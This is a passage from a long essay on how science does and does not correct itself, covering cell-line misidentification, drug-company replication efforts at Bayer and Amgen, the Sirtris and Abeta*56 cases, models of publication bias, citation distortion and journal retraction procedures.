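However, looking up a cell line's name in a register doesn't replace testing the cells, because the register lists only lines already found to be misidentified. *CFM* (2026), a paper on measuring the forces that cells exert, reports that its authors checked their lines against the latest ICLAC register but did no STR test, relying mostly on how the cells looked and grew.

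A lookup may also find nothing because the line never existed. Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues (2024), in *Misspellings or "miscellings"*, identified 23 names of supposed human cell lines that they could not trace to any source. They examined 420 papers mentioning eight of the names, and 235 of those papers treated seven of the names as independent lines. No publication described how the seven were established. Authors said they had obtained six from cell banks, but the banks' catalogues did not list them. Richardson (2024), one of the study's authors, writes that untraceable and contaminated lines have left the biomedical literature full of results that others cannot reproduce.

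An STR test is very cheap compared with the research that depends on it. Nardone put the price at a few hundred dollars in 2006. *STRprofiler* (2024) cites an estimate that research using just two of HeLa's aliases, HEp-2 and Intestine 407, cost more than $900 million and produced nearly 10,000 articles. That is about $90,000 an article, so testing the cells would have added less than 1% to the cost, although many of the articles were published before the test existed.

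Laboratories need to keep testing their cell lines. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) reports that 4.7% of the established human lines customers sent to a British testing company in 2024 were misidentified, as were 2.4% of those sent in 2025. These customers are not typical, since they care enough to test or already suspect a problem, and two years are too few to establish a trend. But none of the misidentified lines was on the ICLAC register, so the mix-ups had probably happened in the customers' own laboratories. Checking the register would not have caught them, and without testing, the laboratories would have gone on collecting data from the wrong cells.

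## Drug companies' attempts to build on academic findings

Biologists could use mislabeled cells for decades because the wrong label did not stop their experiments from working. A drug company, however, needs the published effect to appear in its own experiments. If a paper reports that blocking a protein shrinks tumours, a company may adopt that protein as a *drug target*, the molecule that a new drug should act on. Its scientists then need a laboratory test in which blocking the protein has a measurable effect, so that they can compare thousands of candidate compounds. If the published effect does not appear, they cannot make that comparison.

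Drug companies have a financial reason to check academic findings early. Developing a drug for one target can cost hundreds of millions of euros, while checking a target at the German drug company Bayer took 6 to 12 months and sometimes three or four full-time staff. Most companies therefore try to reproduce the effect in their own laboratories before they invest heavily, a step called *target validation*.

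Target validation is close to dedicated replication, but the company pays for it only because it wants to use the finding. This supports Hull's view that scientists check what their own work depends on. It does not support the view that deliberate checking is a waste, since companies choose to validate targets rather than wait for a failed drug to reveal an error.

### What Bayer and Amgen reported

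In 2011 three Bayer scientists published an analysis of the company's early projects in cancer, women's health and cardiovascular disease over the previous four years. They sent a questionnaire to the scientists involved, and 23 laboratory heads described 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer. The published data agreed completely with Bayer's own in only about 20–25% of projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies considerably prolonged validation or, more often, ended the project. A trade report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good is published academic research?* (2011) overstated this result by implying that all the projects with inconsistencies, which it put at 65%, had been abandoned.

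Differences in method did not explain the failures. Some Bayer teams copied the published experiment exactly, while others changed the cells or the measurements. Findings that held up tended to hold up in other models too, while the rest could fail even when a team copied the experiment exactly.

A finding was also no more likely to hold up if more independent groups had published on the target. This is a problem for the argument from use, which is supposed to be strongest for findings with many users. But with only 67 projects, the analysis could have missed anything except a strong relationship.

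Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, described a similar effort at the American company Amgen, where Glenn Begley had led cancer research. Over about ten years, his department tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers before pursuing their ideas. It confirmed 6 (11%). When an attempt failed, the scientists tried to contact the original authors, exchange reagents and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. This makes it harder to blame the failures on a lack of tacit knowledge.

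Other researchers had cited the unconfirmed papers at least as often as the confirmed ones. In the most prominent journals, the unconfirmed papers averaged 248 citations and the confirmed ones 231. In the less prominent journals, the averages were 169 and 13. However, the average of 13 comes from a handful of papers, and one unconfirmed paper with 1,909 citations raised the average of 169.

Some of the unconfirmed papers had led to hundreds of others that extended the original claim without testing it. Some had also led to clinical trials, so patients had probably taken treatments that were unlikely to work. If the original claims were false, hundreds of later studies had not revealed this.

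### Why 11% confirmed does not mean 89% false

Amgen deliberately selected papers that reported something completely new, and such claims are riskier than most. Its standard for reproduction was also strict. Begley and Ellis counted a finding as not reproduced if it was not robust enough "to drive a drug-development programme", and the Amgen scientists tried findings in additional experimental models, so a finding that was true of only one strain of mice could fail.

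How much this matters depends on how often true findings fail such a test. Assuming no false finding passes, a pass rate of 11% means that about 23% of the 53 findings were true if half of the true ones pass, and about 45% if only a quarter do.

Outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate, because neither company named the papers or released its data. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, attribute this to proprietary concerns and point out that it prevents anyone from working out why the attempts failed. There was also no common protocol. Bayer's figures come from laboratory heads' descriptions of their projects, and the Bayer scientists accepted that other laboratories might fail to reproduce Bayer's results too. Begley and Ellis thought that some of the same papers might be in both reports, so the two may not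 be fully independent.

A writer for the blog Science-Based Medicine found it odd that Begley and Ellis were so surprised, because early scientific results are usually messy. That is a reasonable defence of publishing bold claims that turn out to be wrong, but it does not explain why so many later researchers built on those claims without checking them.

Validation can also reject a true finding. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine for identifying which ideas should go on to clinical trials. Many of the ideas it selects seem not to hold up, but nobody knows how often it rejects ones that would have worked. A company that drops a target after a failed validation has no reason to find out whether that was a mistake.

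### Projects that published their data

Academic researchers later did similar checks publicly. Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) announced the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*. They wrote that many people believe that work building on a finding has reproduced it. They planned to repeat selected experiments directly, using protocols that reviewers would approve before the laboratory work began.

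The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers (by coincidence, the same number as Amgen's) and managed 50, from 23 papers. One obstacle was missing information. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that the data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. Anyone trying to build on these papers would often have had the same problem.

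The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative looked at more ordinary research. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) describes how laboratories across the country repeated published Brazilian experiments that used three common methods.

| Project | What it tested | Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 67 projects, papers unnamed | published data completely in line with Bayer's | about 20–25% |
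| Amgen | 53 landmark papers, unnamed | robust enough for a drug programme | 11% |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | 97 positive effects from prominent papers | at least three of five statistical criteria | 40% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 47 experiments from Brazilian papers | five criteria, applied separately | 15–45% |

The standards differ too much to rank the success rates. But the open projects show that low rates also occur outside companies with secret data and commercial standards.

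The cancer project also suggests why a company might reject a finding that is not entirely false. Errington and colleagues found that 79% of the positive effects went in the same direction when repeated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. With that reduction, a treatment that had seemed to shift a measurement by two standard deviations would shift it by only 0.3. A company would probably look for another target, even though an academic could still call such an effect real.

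Without this kind of checking, the first sensitive test of a finding may be a clinical trial. Errington and colleagues cite the ALS Therapy Development Institute, which tested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had reported benefits. None worked. Eight had already gone into clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of participants, and all eight failed. Trying to use the findings did expose the errors, but far too late to satisfy the speed condition.

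### GlaxoSmithKline's purchase of Sirtris

A drug company can also build on a finding by buying the laboratory that produced it. SIRT1 is an enzyme that removes acetyl groups from other proteins. In 2003 the biologist David Sinclair and colleagues reported that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, activated the yeast version of the enzyme and made yeast live longer. Sinclair co-founded Sirtris to find stronger activators. In 2007 he and Sirtris reported three compounds that were 1,000 times as potent as resveratrol, one of which made obese mice and rats more sensitive to insulin. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) completed its purchase of Sirtris in June 2008 for about $720 million.

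A public warning had appeared three years earlier. Sinclair's team had measured the enzyme's activity using a short piece of protein with a fluorescent dye attached. In 2005 Brian Kennedy and colleagues reported that resveratrol activated SIRT1 in the test tube only when the dye was present. Natural proteins carry no such dye, so resveratrol might not increase SIRT1's activity on them.

Two of GSK's competitors then published evidence on the same problem. *Resveratrol is Not a Direct Activator of SIRT1 Enzyme Activity* (Beher, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reported Amgen's tests of resveratrol. A Pfizer team led by Kay Ahn tested Sirtris's compounds and could reproduce the 2007 result only when it used a fluorescent piece of protein. *Health benefits of red-wine chemical unclear* (Buchen, 2010) reports that one of the compounds failed to lower blood sugar in the team's obese mice, and that a few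 of the mice died.

Sirtris's defenders had answers to both results. Sinclair suggested that Pfizer's compounds, which its own chemists had made, might have been impure. Leonard Guarente, an adviser to Sirtris, said that the compounds might need the dye in a test tube but not in a living cell. But another group found that two of the compounds had one of their supposed effects even in cells without SIRT1, so they must have been acting in some other way.

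The best defence came from Hubbard, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for a Common Mechanism of SIRT1 Regulation by Allosteric Activators*. They suspected that the bulky dye was imitating amino acids that occur in some of the enzyme's natural targets. They tested pieces of two such proteins without the dye, and the compounds did speed up the reaction. They then changed a single amino acid in SIRT1. The altered enzyme still worked, but the compounds hardly activated it, and in muscle precursor cells that had only this version, they no longer increased energy production. This is hard to explain if the compounds bypass SIRT1 altogether. The experiment is a good one, even though 14 of the 30 authors worked for Sirtris and Sinclair was a paid consultant with patents at stake.

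The critics were right that the original test could not show how the compounds would act on natural proteins in general. The defenders showed that the compounds can directly activate SIRT1 when it acts on some natural sequences. It is still unclear whether this explains the benefits in animals, and *Lysine Acetylation as a Regulatory Mechanism in Cardiometabolic Disease* (2026) describes the mechanism as controversial.

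GSK closed Sirtris's site in Massachusetts within days of the 2013 paper. A spokeswoman told Xconomy that the research had been "highly successful" and that GSK would continue it elsewhere. But GSK had not started any new clinical programmes, because it still lacked the tools to establish that the compounds acted directly on SIRT1. *GSK moves to shutter Sirtris' Cambridge office, integrate R&D* (Carroll and McBride) reports that GSK had dropped at least two compounds after early tests in people. Another compound, SRT2104, did not improve glucose or insulin control in a 28-day trial in patients with type 2 diabetes.

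These failures are weak evidence about how the compounds work, since a drug could activate SIRT1 and still not help with diabetes. For the argument from use, the trials were a sensitive test of whether GSK had a medicine, but not of Sinclair's claim about the enzyme.

GSK may have checked the findings before the purchase, or it may have judged that a small chance of a new class of drugs was worth $720 million. Either way, the case shows that money at stake does not always favour correction. A company gains by spotting a flaw before it buys, but once it owns the finding, it has reason to defend it.

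### Why failures stay private

Pfizer and Amgen published their sirtuin results, but companies usually keep such failures to themselves. The Bayer scientists remarked that few publications dealt with the problem, although everyone they spoke to seemed to know about it.

Confidentiality agreements sometimes prevent companies from disclosing failed replications. Fox News reported in 2012 that some of the original authors had made Amgen's scientists sign agreements before helping them, which barred Amgen from disclosing results that contradicted theirs. This made it harder to publish Amgen's failed replications, which were more convincing because the original authors had helped.

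The time and expense involved are probably a more common reason for not publishing. A few failed experiments can justify dropping a target, but a published refutation has to persuade people who would prefer not to believe it. That requires more controls, more repeats and months of writing, all for a project the company has already abandoned. Staying silent may even help the company if a competitor is spending money on the same target.

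Academics have less reason than drug companies to keep a failed replication secret, but they have more to fear from disclosing it. According to *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), journals often have no interest in negative results, and researchers can be reluctant to contradict a famous investigator. A junior scientist may also worry that people will blame the failure on poor technique, and would get little credit even if they believed the result.

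If laboratories don't report their failures, nobody can pool the results, and other laboratories waste work repeating them. Ten laboratories that spend nine months each, one after another, on the same false target use up seven and a half years of work. A convincing report from the first could save the other nine a combined total of up to six years and nine months.

A published failure can still be hard to find. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public index of replication attempts, lists no attempts to replicate Beher and colleagues' paper, although Pfizer tested resveratrol again and published the same conclusion. According to the atlas, a missing record means only that nobody has indexed an attempt.

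### Laboratories that could not find Aβ*56

Alzheimer's research has a well-documented example of private failure. Amyloid beta is the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. By the early 2000s, many researchers suspected that smaller, soluble clumps of it did more damage than the plaques. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had isolated one such clump, Aβ*56, from mouse brains. When they injected it into young rats, the rats became much worse at remembering where a platform was hidden in a maze. About 2,300 scholarly articles had cited the paper by 2022.

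Several laboratories looked for Aβ*56 and could not find it, but few published that result. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard did, reporting in two 2008 papers that he could not detect it in human tissue or fluids. Cure Alzheimer's Fund (2022), a charity, disclosed that it had paid for a failed attempt to reproduce the results and had then decided not to fund any more work on Aβ*56. It disclosed this only after Lesné had been publicly accused of manipulating images. Denis Vivien, who had supervised Lesné in France, told *Science* that he had once withdrawn a manuscript they were writing together because he doubted some of its images, which others in his laboratory could not reproduce.

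These failures were hard to interpret because such clumps readily turn into other forms, so a laboratory that found nothing might have handled the samples badly. Ashe made this argument in comments to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, and said her staff regularly detected Aβ*56 in some of their mice. This is another example of Collins's regress, because only people who find the clump count as competent to look for it.

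In 2021 Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, was investigating research behind an unrelated drug when he came across complaints about Lesné's images. He found bands in the paper's images that looked like copies of one another, a problem that can be checked without any skill in handling amyloid. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. The *Retraction Note* (2024) cites splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Lesné disagreed with the retraction, and Ashe agreed to it reluctantly, according to Medical Xpress (2024), because she believed that her later research had confirmed the findings. The manipulation removes the original reason for believing in Aβ*56, though it does not prove that Aβ*56 does not exist.

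Colin Masters, an Alzheimer's researcher in Melbourne, told Alzforum that the Aβ*56 affair was a good example of science correcting itself. He has a point about the people who tried to use the finding. Cure Alzheimer's Fund says that virtually nobody except Lesné and his collaborators pursued Aβ*56, so most specialists seem to have stopped relying on it long before the retraction. But each had to learn this from their own failed attempts or from gossip, and the retraction came 18 years after the paper was published.

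Researchers disagree about how much harm the Aβ*56 paper did. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told Piller that it had wasted public funding and led people to base experiments on its results. Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, replied that *Science* had exaggerated its influence, and other specialists told Alzforum that the field would have developed much the same without it. Many researchers cited the paper as general support for the idea that soluble clumps are toxic, for which there was plenty of other evidence. Most of the 2,300 citing articles therefore probably did not depend on Aβ*56 and could not have tested it.

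### Attempts to publish the failures

Begley and Ellis proposed that journals link a prominent paper to later results that contradict it, perhaps with a tag showing whether anyone has confirmed its main findings. A scientist choosing a drug target could then learn of a failed replication without having to know whom to ask. They also wanted funders and journals to treat negative data as no less informative than positive data.

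In 2016 Amgen and the publisher F1000Research opened an online channel for attempts to reproduce laboratory findings, starting with three that had failed at Amgen. This went further than the 2012 report, because readers could see which claims had failed and how Amgen had tested them. But such a channel depends on volunteers, and although it makes publication easier, it gives a company little reason to spend time on a drug target it has dropped.

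The cancer project is an example of fuller disclosure. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* gives the status of the team's unfinished work on 11 papers, including four for which it had begun experiments but obtained no results. The project's staff had a reason to write up even these because publishing was part of its purpose, whereas a company trying to develop a drug or a laboratory pursuing its own research has no such reason.

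## How publication bias and citation turn false claims into accepted facts

If failed attempts stay private, scientists have to judge a claim by the published results, most of which support it. Once enough supporting papers appear, a field may stop treating the claim as open to question. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, call this step *canonization*. Researchers then take the claim for granted, textbooks present it without alternatives, and journal editors rarely want another study that merely confirms it. A canonized claim can still be false, because the term describes what a community accepts.

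*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that canonization, the acceptance of a claim as fact, matters more than publication. A false finding that everyone ignores does little harm, but one that becomes accepted can use up grant money and misdirect treatment, as the belief that stress causes ulcers did.

Scientists usually accept a claim as fact only after several different experiments support it. In the early 2000s, for example, biologists proposed that an enzyme called Dicer starts the process by which cells use RNA to silence genes. Researchers tested parts of this claim in flies, yeast, plants, mice and human cells before the field accepted it. Using different experiments protects a field against one bad result, but not if experiments that fail to support the claim are never published.

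### A model of how claims become facts

Nissen and colleagues' model follows a single claim:

1. The claim is either true or false, and the community starts with some degree of belief in it, such as 50%.
2. Researchers test it repeatedly. A test of a false claim gives a positive result 5% of the time, and a test of a true one does so 80% of the time.
3. Every positive result gets published, but only some of the negative ones do.
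4. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, as if nothing were missing.
5. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, and the claim becomes a fact, or falls below a lower one, such as 0.1%, and the community rejects it.

The error rates and thresholds can vary, but the important assumption is that readers do not allow for the missing results. Nissen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that researchers can seldom tell how strong the bias in their field is. In other ways these readers are better than real ones, since they know the error rates and never miscalculate.

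With the rates above, a positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (80% versus 5%), so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim should be 94% confident after one positive result, or 17% confident after one negative result.

Positive results therefore move belief further than negative ones. On a logarithmic scale, a positive result adds ln 16 ≈ 2.77 and a negative one subtracts 1.56, so it takes about 1.8 negative results to cancel a positive one. Suppose that researchers test a false claim 1,000 times and get 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. Readers need to see about 89 of the negative results to offset the 50 positive ones. As a share of all negative results, this is

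(0.05 × 2.77) / (0.95 × 1.56) ≈ 0.094.

If journals publish less than about 9% of the negative results, belief in the false claim rises on average with each new paper. Continuing the research, which Peirce relied on to correct errors, then entrenches this one.

A community that publishes more than 9% of its negative results can still accept a false claim, because the 9% figure describes only what happens on average. Testing stops once belief reaches a threshold, and a few early positive results can push it that far before the negative ones arrive. In a community that starts at 50% belief, one positive result is enough to reach a 90% threshold, and three in a row are enough to reach 99.9%. The table gives the chance that such a community ends up accepting a false claim.

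| Negative results published | Accepted as fact at 90% belief | Accepted as fact at 99.9% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% | 42% |
| 20% | 28% | 6% |
| 100% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim greatly reduces the risk of accepting a false one when a fifth of negative results are published, but increases that risk when only a twentieth are, because belief in the false claim has more time to drift upward over a longer series of papers. Nissen and colleagues found the same pattern and reported that the starting belief usually made little difference. When studies are weaker, more negative results need to be published. With 60% power and a strict threshold, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

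Flexible analysis is even more damaging. If researchers try several analyses and report only the one that gives a positive result, the real rate of false positives may be 25% while readers still assume 5%. A thousand tests of a false claim then give 250 positive results and 750 negative ones, and readers would need to see about 59% of the negative results to keep their belief in the claim from rising. At that rate, some false claims become accepted as facts even if journals publish everything.

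*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues that publication bias is just the ordinary false positives of any science that uses statistics, not a separate problem. The table is hard to reconcile with this view, since every row has the same 5% false positive rate, yet the chance of accepting a false claim at the strict threshold ranges from under 0.1% to 90%. But the paper is right that the debate neglects false negatives. Studies that are individually inconclusive may reveal a real effect when pooled, which can't happen if their results go unpublished.

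### How many negative results get out

Drug trials provide the best evidence, because companies register them with regulators before the results are known. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. A negative trial was therefore about 13% as likely as a positive one to be accurately reported in print, not far above the 9% level. Another five negative trials were published as positive, so readers counted them as support.

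*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology between standard papers and Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The share of positive results was 96% in the standard papers and 44% in the Registered Reports. If ordinary studies also got positive results only 44% of the time, a negative result would have to be about 3% as likely to be published as a positive one to explain the 96%. The true figure is probably higher than 3%, because psychologists may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, and flexible analysis may produce some of the positive results in standard papers.

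Negative results are also most useful where positive results are least reliable. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that if a test is better than chance and a positive result is more likely to be false than true, a negative result is more likely to be right than wrong. In The Economist's example with a power of 0.4, most of the positive results were false, but 855 of the 915 negative results (93%) were correct. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that omitting negative results also affects AI systems, which learn from the same lopsided literature.

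### Beta amyloid in muscle

Even a published negative result has no effect if nobody cites it. The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied this problem in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), which traced how a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, spread through the literature. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, the protein in Alzheimer's plaques, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and damages them.

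He searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that might discuss the claim. Of the 766 he found, 242 addressed the specific molecules involved. From these he extracted each statement about the claim and the 675 citations given for those statements. He recorded whether each paper had its own data and whether each citation was supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with relevant data.

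Four papers with original data had become authorities for the claim. All came from the same laboratory, and none reported how many muscle fibres were affected. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

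The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each contrary paper. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Hostility to a rival group does not fully explain it, because the laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the contrary ones. One of those two never received another citation from that laboratory, although the laboratory cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

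Review articles made the imbalance worse, a process that Greenberg calls *amplification*. He counted the chains of citations leading from one paper to the next, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. The reviews contained no new data, but they directed readers to the supportive experiments. Greenberg's total of more than 220,000 supportive chains is weaker evidence than the 94% figure, because chains multiply quickly wherever papers cite several predecessors.

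Some citations also changed what the earlier papers had claimed. One paper had suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting claims about this timing, nine led to papers that did not discuss it. Another team had found the amyloid precursor protein in a few fibres from two patients and in none from three others, and three later papers cited this as confirmation.

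Greenberg suggests that the belief was an *information cascade*, in which people adopt the prevailing view because others have, regardless of their own evidence. Each author who repeats a claim and cites it makes it look better supported to the next. Suppose a reader sees one positive experiment and two reviews that repeat its result. The experiment should raise the reader's belief in the claim from 50% to 94%, but a reader who mistakes the three papers for three experiments will reach 99.98%.

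This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls citing three twin studies that agreed with one another in her talks on the genetics of children's language problems. For a year or two she left out a fourth with very different results, although she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

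Citation bias can undo the benefit of publishing negative results. If readers come across papers in proportion to their citations, each contrary paper in Greenberg's network was about 4% as visible as a supportive one. In Nissen and colleagues' model, that difference would be enough to raise belief in a false claim even if journals published every result.

Greenberg examined belief in the claim, not its truth, and because he studied only one claim, his figures may not be typical. He also found bias or invented support in eight of nine successful grant applications, but he had requested 27, and the US National Institutes of Health released only those nine. Monarch Initiative's *Inclusion Body Myositis*, an entry in a database of disease mechanisms, accepts that some patients' muscle contains clumps of protein that include beta amyloid. But it notes that the positive evidence comes almost entirely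 from the original laboratory, and that a broad survey of proteins in the damaged areas did not report any enrichment of beta amyloid. The entry cites Greenberg's analysis as one reason for doubt, so it is not fully independent of his work.

### A letter about hospital patients

Citation can also turn a finding that may be true into a false claim. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, summarise it as reporting a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had been given narcotics. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months to treat back pain.

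In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues published an analysis of the letter's 608 citations. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% cited the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, when the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market. One author who cited the letter, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

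Correcting this mistake required studying the patients whom the letter left out, because faithfully repeating Porter and Jick's study might well have given the same answer. Rutgers' *The four sentence letter behind the rise of OxyContin* cites a 2015 review of 38 studies of people taking opioids for chronic pain, which put the average rate of addiction between 8% and 12%. The studies varied enormously, but even 8% is a substantial risk.

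Doctors relied on the claim every day when they prescribed opioids, but this did not expose the error quickly either. At an addiction rate of 10%, a doctor still sees nine patients in ten who do not become addicted, and may take a request for a higher dose as a sign of untreated pain. Thirty-seven years after printing the letter, the journal added a warning that authors had cited it "heavily and uncritically".

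It is unclear how much harm the letter did. David Juurlink, one of Leung's coauthors, told reporters that its role was difficult to overstate. Becker and Fiellin think the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on medical care, and see it as an example of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. Counting citations cannot resolve this, because citations don't show why doctors prescribed.

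### How often citations are wrong

Misquotation is common well beyond these two cases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. It found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The other errors were smaller, such as writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients, or citing a review instead of the original study. Error rates differed widely between studies but showed no sign of falling since the 1980s.

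These figures do not measure whether the errors favour the claims authors want to make. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, distinguish inaccurate citation from bias, which pushes citations in one direction, and from noise, unwanted variation in what authors choose to cite. Random mistakes would make a literature less clear without necessarily making a false claim look true. The errors in the myositis and opioid papers, however, were mostly in the same direction.

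Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for a "telephone effect", in which claims change as authors pass them on. They used software to score how closely a citing sentence matches a claim in the cited paper, from 1 (a different claim) to 5 (the same claim). They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim and matched in field and year. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, an earlier paper that had described the claim. The papers that cited an intermediary scored an average of 0.06 lower, a very small difference. They were also less faithful to the original when the intermediary was less faithful.

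The real effect may be larger. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who learn of a study through an intermediary but cite only the original, and Chen and colleagues would have counted them as having gone straight to the original. However, their score measures similarity, so a low score can mean a loose summary rather than a false one. The average effect could also be slight even if a few claims were badly distorted, and the harm would come from those claims.

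AI writing tools are now another source of poor citations. In tests for *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models made 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources, and only 37% of these citations fully supported the claim. Some references do not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published papers, including 18 of the 30 references in one article on urinary surgery.

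### What can still stop a false claim

In Nissen and colleagues' model, true claims nearly always become accepted facts despite publication bias, because most tests support them. Acceptance is therefore still evidence that a claim is true, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many negative results go unpublished. If half of all claims are true and a claim is accepted once confidence in it reaches 99.9%, about 94% of accepted facts are true when journals publish 20% of negative results. When they publish 5%, only about 53% are true, so an outsider learns almost nothing from a claim's acceptance.

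Readers could also allow for the bias, as Bruner and Holman recommend. A reader who knew that only 5% of negative results are published would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 1.9 for each published positive result, instead of 16. A published negative result would multiply them by 0.025, enough to outweigh five positive ones. This reader's belief in a false claim would fall, on average, with each new paper. But the reader has to know what share of negative results goes unpublished and has to find the negative papers that do appear, and the reviews in Greenberg's network did not help readers find them.

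Meta-analysis can help if journals publish chance results in both directions, because these roughly cancel out, as they did in Romero and Sprenger's simulations. It works less well for a claim like the one about Dicer, which rests on many kinds of experiment with no common quantity to average.

A better defence is that well-known claims attract critics, because a negative result is more newsworthy when it contradicts an accepted idea. This happened in evolutionary biology with the hypothesis that animals prefer symmetrical mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common once the idea was established. When Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the claim, far fewer false claims became accepted as facts in their model. They doubt that journals publish negative results this readily, since refutations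 rarely appear anywhere as prestigious as the original. In Greenberg's case nobody even disputed the contrary data, and authors can go on citing a finding after a replication has failed.

Researchers may also lose interest before a claim reaches either threshold. This is more likely to happen with false claims, because tests of them produce more conflicting results. The community then never accepts the claim, but newcomers can still find the old positive papers and build on them.

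Nissen and colleagues' last reason for hope is a version of the argument from use. They write that facts depend on one another, so a false one will soon conflict with others until the field has to reconsider, and that a paper resolving the conflict will be easy to publish. Their model treats each claim separately, so it provides no evidence for this. Biochemists had results that conflicted with Chang's protein structure in just this way, but reviewers sided with the accepted structure.

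Nissen and colleagues also limit their model to modest facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. They exclude claims like "smoking causes cancer," which rest on far more research and have survived challenges from well-funded opponents who had strong motives to find flaws. Most findings that a laboratory relies on daily are modest facts of the kind the model covers.

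## Retractions, errata and published comments

*Formal correction* is a change to the published record that warns readers of a problem, unlike organic correction, which leaves the paper unchanged.

### What a journal can do

| Instrument | What it tells readers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum or correction | Part of the paper is wrong, but the main findings stand | The editor, usually at the authors' request |
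| Expression of concern | There is serious doubt, and nobody has resolved it yet | The editor |
| Retraction | Nobody should rely on the paper | The editor, often with the publisher; authors, universities or readers may ask for it |
| Published comment | Another researcher disputes the paper | The editor, who usually invites the authors to reply |

A retraction need not mean fraud, or even that the finding is false. In October 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a trial of Long COVID treatments because the authors had not reported the dosing of one drug. It published a new version the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026).

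A complaint usually goes through these steps:

1. A reader writes to the authors or the journal, or posts a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers.
2. The editor asks the authors for an explanation and perhaps for their original data.
3. If the editor suspects misconduct, the authors' university investigates, and the journal often waits for the result.
4. The editor decides what to do, and the publisher may soften the wording of the notice to avoid being sued.
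5. The journal publishes the notice and links it to the paper, and literature databases copy it.

Complaints can stall at any of these steps. Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* argues that publishers may fear for their reputations, and that many wait for universities, whose inquiries sometimes take years. Even willing authors can't always get a correction published. In 2015 the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne sent *Science* corrections to two of his papers, but the journal didn't publish them, which it later attributed to an error. Stanford began investigating his work in late 2022, while he was its president, and he retracted the two papers in 2023. Castillo (2023), in *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't*, uses the case to show how badly the process works.

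### Whether the record matters if specialists already know

A retraction may look like a formality if the people who would build on the finding already distrust it, as most specialists seem to have distrusted Aβ*56.

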